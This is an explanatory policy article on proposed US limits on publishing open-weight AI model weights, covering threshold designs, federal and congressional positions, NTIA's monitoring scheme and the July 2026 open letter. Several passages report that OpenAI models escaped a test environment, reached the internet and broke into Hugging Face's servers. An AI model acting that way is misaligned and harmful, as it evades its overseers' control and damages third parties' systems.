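# Proposed capability ceilings on the release of American open-weight AI models

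## What a capability ceiling on open weights would be

A capability ceiling on open-weight AI models is a proposed rule that would ban developers from publishing a model's weights, or require them to get permission first, once the model passes a set level of dangerous capability. The dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act outside human control. The United States has no such ceiling, and federal policy encourages American companies to publish more models. But during 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and researchers made several proposals that would or could amount to one.

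### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and together they determine how it responds to any input. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying the finished weights takes almost none. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and the full code. People who download the weights therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they have little need to, since they can already run and modify it.

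People who have a model's weights can run it on their own machines without an account, feed it private data, train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning) and share the result. American companies already build on Chinese weights this way. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Independence from the developer can also matter in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a commercial model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work, so the company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

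The alternative to publishing a model's weights is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). Publication differs from hosted access in three ways that matter for a ceiling.

Nobody can recall published weights, but a developer can switch off a model it hosts. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could have its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic, unable to check each user's nationality in real time, disabled both models for every customer worldwide. If Anthropic had already published the weights, disabling its hosted models would not have stopped the downloaded copies.

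A company that hosts its model can see users' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A company that publishes the weights also loses this oversight once a user runs them privately. Özcan and colleagues note that the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges this difficulty and steers developers of open models towards safeguards and documentation before release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for monitoring. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military projects allegedly used its models anyway.

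The third difference is retraining. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so further training can weaken it. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

### The three dangers

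Biological risk is the risk that a model helps someone design, obtain or produce a dangerous pathogen when they could not have done so alone. According to The Indian Express, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that attackers could quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

Cyber risk is the possibility that a model could find and exploit software weaknesses faster, or against more targets, than human attackers could. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix the weaknesses first, so a test result alone is not enough to determine whether a release would help attackers or defenders more.

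Autonomy risk is the risk that a model pursues a course of action that nobody authorised and its operators cannot stop. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small example, because OpenAI's models had to escape a test environment and reach the internet before they could attack anything.

### Four ways to draw the line

The proposals define the ceiling in four different ways, which an imaginary case can illustrate. Suppose an American company wants to publish the weights of a finished model named Heron. Training Heron took 3 × 10^25 computing operations. In tests, it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in six out of ten attempts. Analysts expect criminals with access to Heron to cause about $300 million of damage over the following year, and no deaths. A Chinese open-weight model that has been free to download since the spring breaks into the same network in five out of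 ten attempts.

A **compute threshold** is a limit on the number of operations used in training. A common estimate of that number is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Heron used less than a third of that, so it falls under the limit. Such a threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly where it stands before training begins and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. But *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, an analysis of American controls on chips and models, points out that the figure does not prove that a model is dangerous. Measures of size can also miss harmful models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a report by the Commerce Department's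 telecommunications agency, gives the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which people make with models far smaller than the 10 billion parameters (weights) at which the agency's category of "dual-use foundation models" starts.

A **capability threshold** is based on tests of what a model can do or help a person do. If the threshold for network intrusion is success in half of all attempts, Heron has crossed it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, uses a threshold of this kind for advanced cyber capability, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". In biology, the usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with the model than with the means they would otherwise have. Tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but their results depend on how the testers run them.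 With a better-defended network or a less patient team, Heron might have succeeded in only four attempts out of ten and stayed below the threshold.

A **harm threshold** is a limit on the damage a model could foreseeably cause. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets one at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Heron, at $300 million and no deaths, falls well below it. But the $300 million is a forecast about what criminals and their victims will do, and no test of Heron could establish it. An analyst who imagined one successful attack on a badly defended payment system might forecast $2 billion.

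The fourth line is **marginal risk**, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. Six attempts against five is a small addition, so Heron probably clears this line as well. One version of this line would use Chinese models as the baseline. In July 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that officials and companies were discussing the capabilities of leading Chinese open models as a reference point for American releases. The report relied on one anonymous source, and *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* found no draft or official confirmation. It also warns that a new model with an equal score can still add scale, reliability or ease of access. If the Chinese model needs an expert to run it and Heron works for a beginner, Heron makes the capability available to many more people. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for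 the next, so a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could all be allowed.

Of the four lines, then, only the capability threshold stops Heron. If the company spent 2 × 10^26 operations on a successor and filtered everything about computer security out of the training text, the successor would cross the compute line but might well pass the intrusion test. A law could therefore reasonably use both lines, requiring developers above the compute line to test their models and using the results to determine what happens next.

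### What could follow from crossing it

Two bills with the same threshold can have very different effects, depending on what a developer must do once its model exceeds it. The lightest requirement is a duty to report, under which the developer may publish the model after telling the government or the public what it has built and what its tests found. Executive Order 14110 worked this way for models above its compute threshold.

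Testing before release is more demanding, but how much more depends on whether the result has consequences. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before providing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and a bad result does not lead to a ban. A test is a release gate only if the developer must keep the weights private until the model passes.

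Under a licence, the developer may not publish until an agency agrees. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a similar proposal, the National AI Charter Act, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State. Her framework would require AI companies to hold a public charter and high-risk systems to receive federal approval before release. Recipients can also be required to hold a licence. NTIA's list of possible restrictions includes export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns more about the risks.

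The last consequence is a prohibition on every model over the line, or a stop order against a single model. Under a stop order, unlike under a licence, the developer may publish unless the government acts in time and makes its case. Anthropic's draft would make this fairly hard for the government, since only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

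Timing matters far more for open weights than for hosted models. If the government learns of a danger a month after launch, a hosting company can still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. If the weights are open, an order to the publisher at that point would remove them from the original download page and from any other hosts that complied, but private copies would remain. A reporting duty or a stop order can therefore work as a ceiling only if the government learns about the model and decides whether to block it before the publisher uploads the weights.

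Proposals also combine these consequences. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation that include testing and auditing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that, along with the tests, the government would have authority to block models deemed unsafe.

### Federal law in December 2026

No federal law or rule in force in early December 2026 sets a capability ceiling on the release of open weights. An American developer may publish a model of any capability without a federal test or licence designed for such releases.

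Some federal measures have come close to a ceiling on open weights without setting one. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties but did not limit release. That same month, the Commerce Department issued an export rule for the weights of advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the rule covered only closed models, and the department announced that it would not enforce it. Executive Order 14409 is still in force, but *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* reports that, under the order's text, the voluntary arrangements do not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The testing framework that followed in August exempts American companies' open models altogether, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The June directive to Anthropic was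 binding, but it concerned two named models that Anthropic hosted.

Congress has not filled the gap. *United States*, a survey of frontier-AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, found in late November that bipartisan proposals for audits, pre-deployment evaluations and shutdown powers had yet to become law. The states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, which is a duty to report in the terms used above. The federal position could change quickly. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and a leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

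### The main positions

Opposition to a ceiling has the longest list of supporters. In July 2026 the signatories of an open letter asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories within days. Because they objected to "premature" restrictions, they could still accept one later. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

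Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for outlawing dangerous open models that fail a safety assessment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They have published an outline but no bill text yet. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* favours conditions that tighten as capability rises, with some weights perhaps available only to verified users.

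| Position | Treatment of a highly capable open model | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling on American open models | The developer decides whether to publish | Signatories of the July letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google; the Business Software Alliance |
| Voluntary tests, with open models exempt for now | The developer decides; the government asks only makers of leading closed models to submit to tests | The Trump administration |
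| Federal approval before release | The weights stay private until the model passes a federal review | Rep. Jayapal; the essay in Tech Policy Press, for a review that open models must pass |
| Stop orders triggered by catastrophic risk | The developer may publish unless the government intervenes | Anthropic, in its draft bill; Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Release in stages | Access widens as evidence of safety accumulates | Özcan and colleagues; the essay in Transformer |

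## Why the 2025 AI Action Plan has no release gate

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, is the main statement of federal policy on open models. Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. None of its thirty sections of recommendations to federal agencies would require a developer to pass a test before publishing a model's weights.

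### What the Plan contains on open models

The AI Action Plan devotes about a page to open-source and open-weight AI, beginning with the practical benefits. Startups can build on an open model without depending on a closed provider, and businesses and governments can use one on data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Academics often need the weights to run rigorous experiments. The White House also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in research, and that America therefore needs leading open models "founded on American values".

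The White House wrote that whether and how to release a model, open or closed, is "fundamentally up to the developer", so the plan sets no release gate for either kind. The government's role is to create "a supportive environment" for open models.

Most of the instructions that follow concern computing power. Companies that want a lot of it often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers, so agencies should help create a financial market for it, like the spot and forward markets for commodities. They should also widen researchers' access through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that shares private companies' computing, models and data. The White House science office should publish a new research strategy. NTIA, which a year earlier had designed a scheme for deciding when to restrict open models, should bring people together to encourage small and medium-sized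 businesses to adopt them.

### What it offers on risk

The *2025 AI Action Plan* warns that the strongest AI models could soon create "novel national security risks", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons (2025; copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents). CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, is to evaluate frontier systems "in partnership with" their developers. The Plan's reason is that American companies lead, so the risks in their models are a likely preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The government would therefore use a bad result to learn what to prepare for. The passage does not require developers to submit models, set a failing score, or specify a consequence for failing.

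CAISI is also to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems that Americans use, and to compare the capabilities and adoption of adversaries' systems with those of American ones. It is separately instructed to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. None of this work affects what Americans may publish.

The biosecurity section comes closest to a binding rule. Every institution that receives federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. The White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is stricter than President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which accepted a supplier's attestation as one way to comply. But the rule applies when someone orders DNA, after a developer has already decided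 whether to publish a model.

If CAISI found that Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, it could share the finding with other agencies and ask the company to wait. The company could still release the model the next day. A Heron user at a federally funded university would have to order DNA from a supplier that screens orders, but someone outside any such institution could look for a supplier that does not.

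Lawyers at Steptoe, a Washington firm, also read the safety measures as mostly guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, but they expected at least some new national-security regulations to follow.

### What the administration inherited

The Plan replaced Biden's order of October 2023, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies working on "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Its definition of these models covers the same dangers as today's proposals: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Adding safeguards did not remove a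 model from the definition.

Until the Commerce Department wrote more exact conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's main threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. A model trained on genomes with as much computing as Heron would have exceeded that threshold by a factor of 300.

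The order also asked for advice about limits on publication. Section 4.4 told the Department of Homeland Security to study models that could help people make such weapons and to recommend ways of regulating their "training, deployment, publication, or use". Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on open weights and recommend a policy. The AI Action Plan complained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is fairly accurate, because the order required reports and commissioned studies, and the studies might have led to regulation.

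### NTIA's three steps

NTIA delivered the open-weights study on 30 July 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* chapter compares three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. In *Recommendations*, it found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude that restrictions were appropriate at the time, or to rule them out for the future. An early ban would also have cut researchers off from the models whose risks they needed to study. The agency's fact sheet, NTIA (2024), limits the advice against restriction to "currently available systems".

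NTIA's scheme starts with collecting evidence. For each risk, the government would keep at least one leading indicator, a threshold for that indicator and a set of possible responses. Closed models would provide much of the early warning, since open models would probably match them later. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the strongest closed models, which would be compulsory where the law allowed. It also wanted criteria for deciding which open models should be tested before developers published the weights, with the results made public where possible. NTIA set no pass mark for these tests, so they would not have been a release gate.

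The government would then compare the indicators with their thresholds. It would also track the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" because a restriction works best before the first open model has the capability. The agency warned against measuring danger by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks, but only the older model was large enough to meet the order's definition.

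NTIA's last step is to act, but only if an indicator crosses its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The government could then keep a class of models from the public, allow only hosted access, require a licence before release, or order download sites not to carry the weights. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene elsewhere, for instance by controlling dangerous materials. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible sources of authority but did not examine the legal question in detail.

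NTIA's *Appendix* works through one example, the risk that AI lets more people make a weapon. Experts would test leading open and closed models to learn how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The responsible agency would use the two answers to find its options in a grid. In the version below, "weights" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a particular class, "materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed model with, say, biological data.

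| Source of the materials | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Materials |
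| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights, materials or fine-tuning | Weights or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Weights | Weights | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The grid lists restricting weights as an option whenever a hobbyist or an average adult could make the weapon, but never when making it takes a doctorate. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate how decisions might work and left the real thresholds to specialists. The grid still ties a possible ceiling to a capability threshold, even though the report is mostly known for advising against restrictions. It was not ready to use, because the government, as NTIA admitted, did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

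### The scheme after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NTIA's report was only advice and needed no revocation, but its scheme depended partly on the order. NTIA had cited the red-team results that developers had to give the government as an example of the evidence it wanted, and the revocation ended that requirement.

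The AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, had planned to test leading models before and after their release. According to Fortune (2026), the administration restructured it and removed the word "safety" from its name, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down shortly after the inauguration. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Kratsios has supported CAISI's mission but stopped short of saying that Congress should write it into law.

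The Action Plan keeps much of NTIA's first step. CAISI would use American models to anticipate what adversaries will have, much as NTIA would have used closed models to anticipate open ones. But the Plan omits the later steps. Its sections on open models, evaluation and biosecurity set no thresholds to compare the results with, and include no restriction on weights that the government could impose later.

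### Was Washington debating a ban?

Kratsios has described a much larger change of policy. On 5 August 2025, after OpenAI announced two open-weight models, he posted that a year earlier "policymakers in DC were debating a ban on open weight models". He added that the Trump administration had "changed course" from day one and wanted America to offer the best open models for export and for others to build on. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* took the post as a sign that he opposed export controls on such models.

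A year before that post, NTIA's report was less than a week old. The agency had considered prohibition, so there had been a debate of some kind, but it advised against restricting the models then available. Fortune (2024) reported that the White House was "coming out in favor" of open-source AI, and Alan Davidson, an assistant secretary of commerce, told the Associated Press, "We recognize the importance of open systems." Kratsios may have been thinking of people in Congress or elsewhere, since the post as quoted names nobody, but the post is misleading as a description of executive policy. The Biden administration had left developers free to publish open weights, and its successor did the same. Trump's officials did abandon the reporting duty and the plan to reconsider if the evidence changed.

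### Four explanations for the missing gate

The plan's passage on open models contains no argument against a release gate, so any explanation has to rely on officials' statements about related questions and on outsiders' inferences.

Competition with China is the best-known explanation. The Plan's introduction describes a race for "global dominance", in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. A week after publication, Kratsios described his own experience of this competition at a think-tank event, transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). During Trump's first term, he had travelled the world trying to persuade ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Many still did not want to buy the Western alternative, and he blamed America for not offering attractive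 packages. He expected the problem to be worse with AI, because governments would feed tax and health records into whichever models they adopted.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) makes a similar connection, calling the push for open-source models surprising but its motive unsurprising.

Rivalry with China explains the promotion of open models better than it explains the missing gate, since it can also be a reason to hold weights back. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. NTIA had listed the same concern among the arguments for restriction. The Plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for new controls on parts of chipmaking machines, so the administration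 was willing to keep technology from China when it thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. With open weights, it must have judged that foreign adoption mattered more than whatever China would learn. Even so, a ceiling that caught only the most dangerous models would leave nearly all of America's open models available for export, which makes competition a better argument for a high ceiling than for no ceiling.

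The administration's dislike of prior approval fits the text better. The Action Plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would paralyse the technology. At the CSIS event, Kratsios said that "fear" had led almost all of the Biden administration's policy on AI, and complained that Biden's order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". His description was loose, since a developer could report a terrible test result under the order and still release the model, but it shows how much he would have disliked a real gate.

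Dean Ball, the Plan's main staff writer, had a more careful objection. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even as a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" he had concerns about where AI would lead, but he worried more that early rules could lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. His views probably influenced the Plan, because he controlled the draft for most of the process. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that agencies often asked for conflicting changes and that whoever controlled the draft settled the conflict.

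Ball also described the Plan as "more of a report" than an executive order. That does little to explain why it has no release gate. A report could not have imposed one, but the Plan could have recommended one, as it did with compulsory DNA screening.

The third explanation is that in 2025 there was too little evidence that open weights added much risk beyond what was already available. This had been NTIA's reason for not restricting them. Kratsios came close to saying this when he told the CSIS audience that the debate of the Biden years had been about "hypothetical risks". But the Plan's section on evaluation contains no finding on marginal risk, and the Plan predicts serious dangers "in the near future". If thin evidence had been the main reason, the Plan could have kept NTIA's thresholds, which were meant to show the government when the evidence was no longer thin. Its silence on thresholds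 suggests that its drafters objected to the gate itself and not just to its timing, although that is an inference and none of them has said so.

Lobbying is the remaining possible explanation. Kratsios said that the administration's request for comments drew 10,000 responses, including some from AI companies, banks, civil society and Hollywood stars. *AI Action Plan*, an encyclopaedia article, summarises what three of the AI companies wanted. OpenAI's proposals covered federal pre-emption of state law, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government adoption of AI. Google asked for energy reform, research funding and international rules that favour innovation. Anthropic concentrated on national-security testing of frontier models, export controls, security at AI companies and energy. The article lists no request from any of them for a release gate. Anthropic got a version of the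 testing it asked for.

Chatham House observed that the Plan's emphasis on speed could only help the industry lobby against regulation, and that the direction of policy seemed to be everything the industry could hope for. Even if that is right, it does not show that lobbying removed a gate that officials would otherwise have included. Kratsios and his colleagues had rejected Biden's approach before the consultation opened.

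### How others judged the omission

Some groups that want more government work on AI safety welcomed the Plan. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, listed the national-security evaluations first but cautioned that everything would depend on how agencies carried out the Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, counted six areas in which the Plan increased oversight or reduced risk. An open-model researcher, writing in their newsletter Interconnects, was most interested in the benefit to academic research and expected it to have the largest long-term effect.

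NTIA had already made the case against this omission in its report, warning in the chapter on policy choices that promoting openness without monitoring would limit the government's ability to understand new risks or prepare for them. If an open model created a new biological or cyber threat, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

The White House gave critics a concrete example in 2026, when it opposed Anthropic's plan to expand preview access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, from about 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That intervention is hard to reconcile with a policy that leaves release to the developer. The Platformer article also blamed Trump's January 2025 order for effectively ending safety-testing requirements, and Fortune pointed out that the administration was now considering policies much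 like those it had condemned. Both articles were about oversight in general, while the essay in Tech Policy Press applies the criticism to open weights and calls for the federal risk review to cover them.

The administration has so far changed its mind only about closed models, since its voluntary tests exempt American open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was in Las Vegas in August 2026 promoting American open-source AI as a top choice for the rest of the world.

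## The case for no ceiling on American open models

The best-known statement of the case against restricting open weights is an open letter to American policymakers that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July 2026. The signatories argue that open models make the country safer as well as richer.

### The July 2026 letter

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet. Its signatories expect open weights to do something similar for AI. Most of the practical benefits it lists are also in the AI Action Plan, and it adds that competition would lower prices.

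They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of what they publish and modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They ask Washington for computing power for startups and researchers, and for shared datasets and testing tools. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

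The immediate dispute was about Chinese models. Earlier that month Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models on some benchmarks, and officials and executives were considering whether to restrict Chinese models in the United States, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. On 22 July more than 200 startups, under the name Little Tech Association, wrote to Kratsios and the commerce secretary opposing an outright ban. They warned that such limits could create a monopoly among AI giants, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

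A company could therefore have signed the July letter mainly to keep using Kimi. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter more broadly, as a response to any government impulse to limit open models on safety grounds. He thought worry about such limits was reasonable after what had happened to Claude Fable 5. The letter's wording fits both readings, so a signature is only weak evidence of what a company thinks about a ceiling on American models.

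### Who signed, and what they sell

The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that day that he was "glad to see this", and OpenAI soon signed, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which put the total above 270 on 3 August, has a longer list that includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

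Most of these organisations make money when weights are free. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and is also one of the main American developers of them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power. Mistral, Arcee AI and Reflection build open models, Hugging Face distributes them, and companies such as Replit and DoorDash can cut costs by using them.

Self-interest explains OpenAI's and Google's signatures less easily, because both sell hosted access to their best models and a ceiling would hold back open competitors. But signing committed them to little, since the letter does not require anyone to publish a model and opposes only restrictions that are "premature". Anthropic also sells hosted access, so not signing suited its business, though it was also consistent with the harm threshold in its draft bill.

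### Privacy, control and research

People who hold a copy of a model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. A hospital running an open model on its own machines would have been unaffected when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and its patients' records would never have left the building. Researchers can also examine an open model's internal workings, retrain it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment years later on the same weights.

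However, a ceiling would remove only the models above it, which most users do not need. A hospital that wants summaries of its doctors' notes, for example, does not need a model that can break into a company network. The signatories themselves recommend "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller, specialised models for everything else.

Opponents of a ceiling reasonably answer that it may stay fixed while ordinary models improve. Skill at finding security flaws is closely related to skill at programming. If only the best models can break into a well-defended network today, an ordinary coding assistant may be able to do so in two years, and a fixed ceiling would then prevent the release of its weights. An agency could raise the ceiling as defences improve, but it would get the blame for any attack that followed and little credit for the useful models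 it allowed.

A developer could give selected outside researchers access, under contract, to the weights of models above the ceiling. That would preserve some of the research benefit of open release, but the company would choose who examines its product, and researchers who wanted to be invited back would have a reason to soften their criticism.

### Security work and outside scrutiny

Hugging Face's switch to GLM 5.2 during the July break-in is the best real-world example of the security argument. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it had first tried Fable 5, a closed model whose guardrails could not identify Hugging Face as the victim. With GLM 5.2, the company contained the attack "very quickly", Formosa Deportiva reported.

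Anthropic could have avoided the problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the guardrails for them. That would help large companies with time to apply, but it would do less for a small firm that has never heard of the programme when it discovers an intruder.

The same incident supports the signatories' claim that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The attackers were closed models that carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis cited in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). But the example is awkward for opponents of a ceiling, because OpenAI could shut its models down. If the weights had been public, anyone could have set up the same attack on rented servers.

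The signatories also argue that openness exposes faults. They compare open models with open-source software, where many programmers can read the code, spot a mistake and repair it. The comparison holds for faults that users want fixed. If outside testers find that a model leaks private data or gives bad medical advice, its users have good reason to install a corrected version.

Outside scrutiny of open weights is a strong argument about accidents but a weak one about deliberate misuse. If the fault is that a model will help with an attack, a criminal who has that version will keep it, and publishing the discovery tells other criminals which version to download. Weights are also much harder to read than code. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, but they can't tell from several hundred billion numbers why it behaves that way or whether they have found every fault.

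### Who would gain from a ceiling

Suppose a ceiling prohibits publishing the weights of Heron, the imaginary model that can break into a simulated network, but allows access through an API. Its developer could still charge for every request. A company that planned to give Heron away and earn its money from chips, support or cloud services would lose its product, as would the hundreds of smaller firms that wanted to adapt it. A rule meant to limit danger would in practice move customers towards the companies with the largest hosting businesses, which could afford the lawyers and testers that a licence requires.

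The signatories also argue on safety grounds that if a few providers of closed models serve the whole economy, one breach or bad update affects everybody. They call such providers "single points of failure".

The higher the ceiling, the less it would harm competition. Training a model that reaches a high ceiling is expensive, so the rule would directly bind only a handful of developers, and some of them, such as Meta, are among the richest companies in the world. Startups that train small models would be unaffected. Startups that adapt other developers' large models would be hurt, because they would have to use older open models, pay for access, or use a Chinese model. A low ceiling, or one that required expensive tests of every model, would do much more damage to competition.

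The law could also reduce the advantage it gives closed developers by applying the same tests to hosted models and requiring safeguards for any that exceed the ceiling. Some advantage would remain, because a hosting company can add monitoring and keep selling access to its model.

### Marginal risk, step by step

The most careful argument against a ceiling is about evidence. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that many studies of misuse had shown what someone could do with an open model, but not how much the model added to the risk. It proposed six steps for measuring that added risk, using a world without open models as the baseline. For a decision about a single new release, the baseline should also include the open models that people can already download.

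Suppose two extortionists with rented servers and little hacking skill want to break into the networks of 200 small medical clinics, lock the patient records and demand payment. The question is whether publishing Heron would make this worse. The numbers that follow are imaginary.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst states who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have. "Cyber risk" is too vague, because a foreign intelligence service might gain nothing from Heron while these two gain a lot.
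2. Estimate the existing risk. The extortionists already have a Chinese open model that succeeds in five attempts out of ten. If the clinics are as easy to enter as the test network, they get into 100 of the 200.
3. Account for existing defences. Some clinics keep backups offline and can restore their records without paying. If half do, the extortionists can extort 50 clinics before Heron appears.
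4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Heron succeeds six times out of ten, so they get into 120 clinics and can extort 60. Heron has added ten victims. A good study would test this with people as unskilled as the extortionists, because a score achieved by expert testers may not carry over to them.
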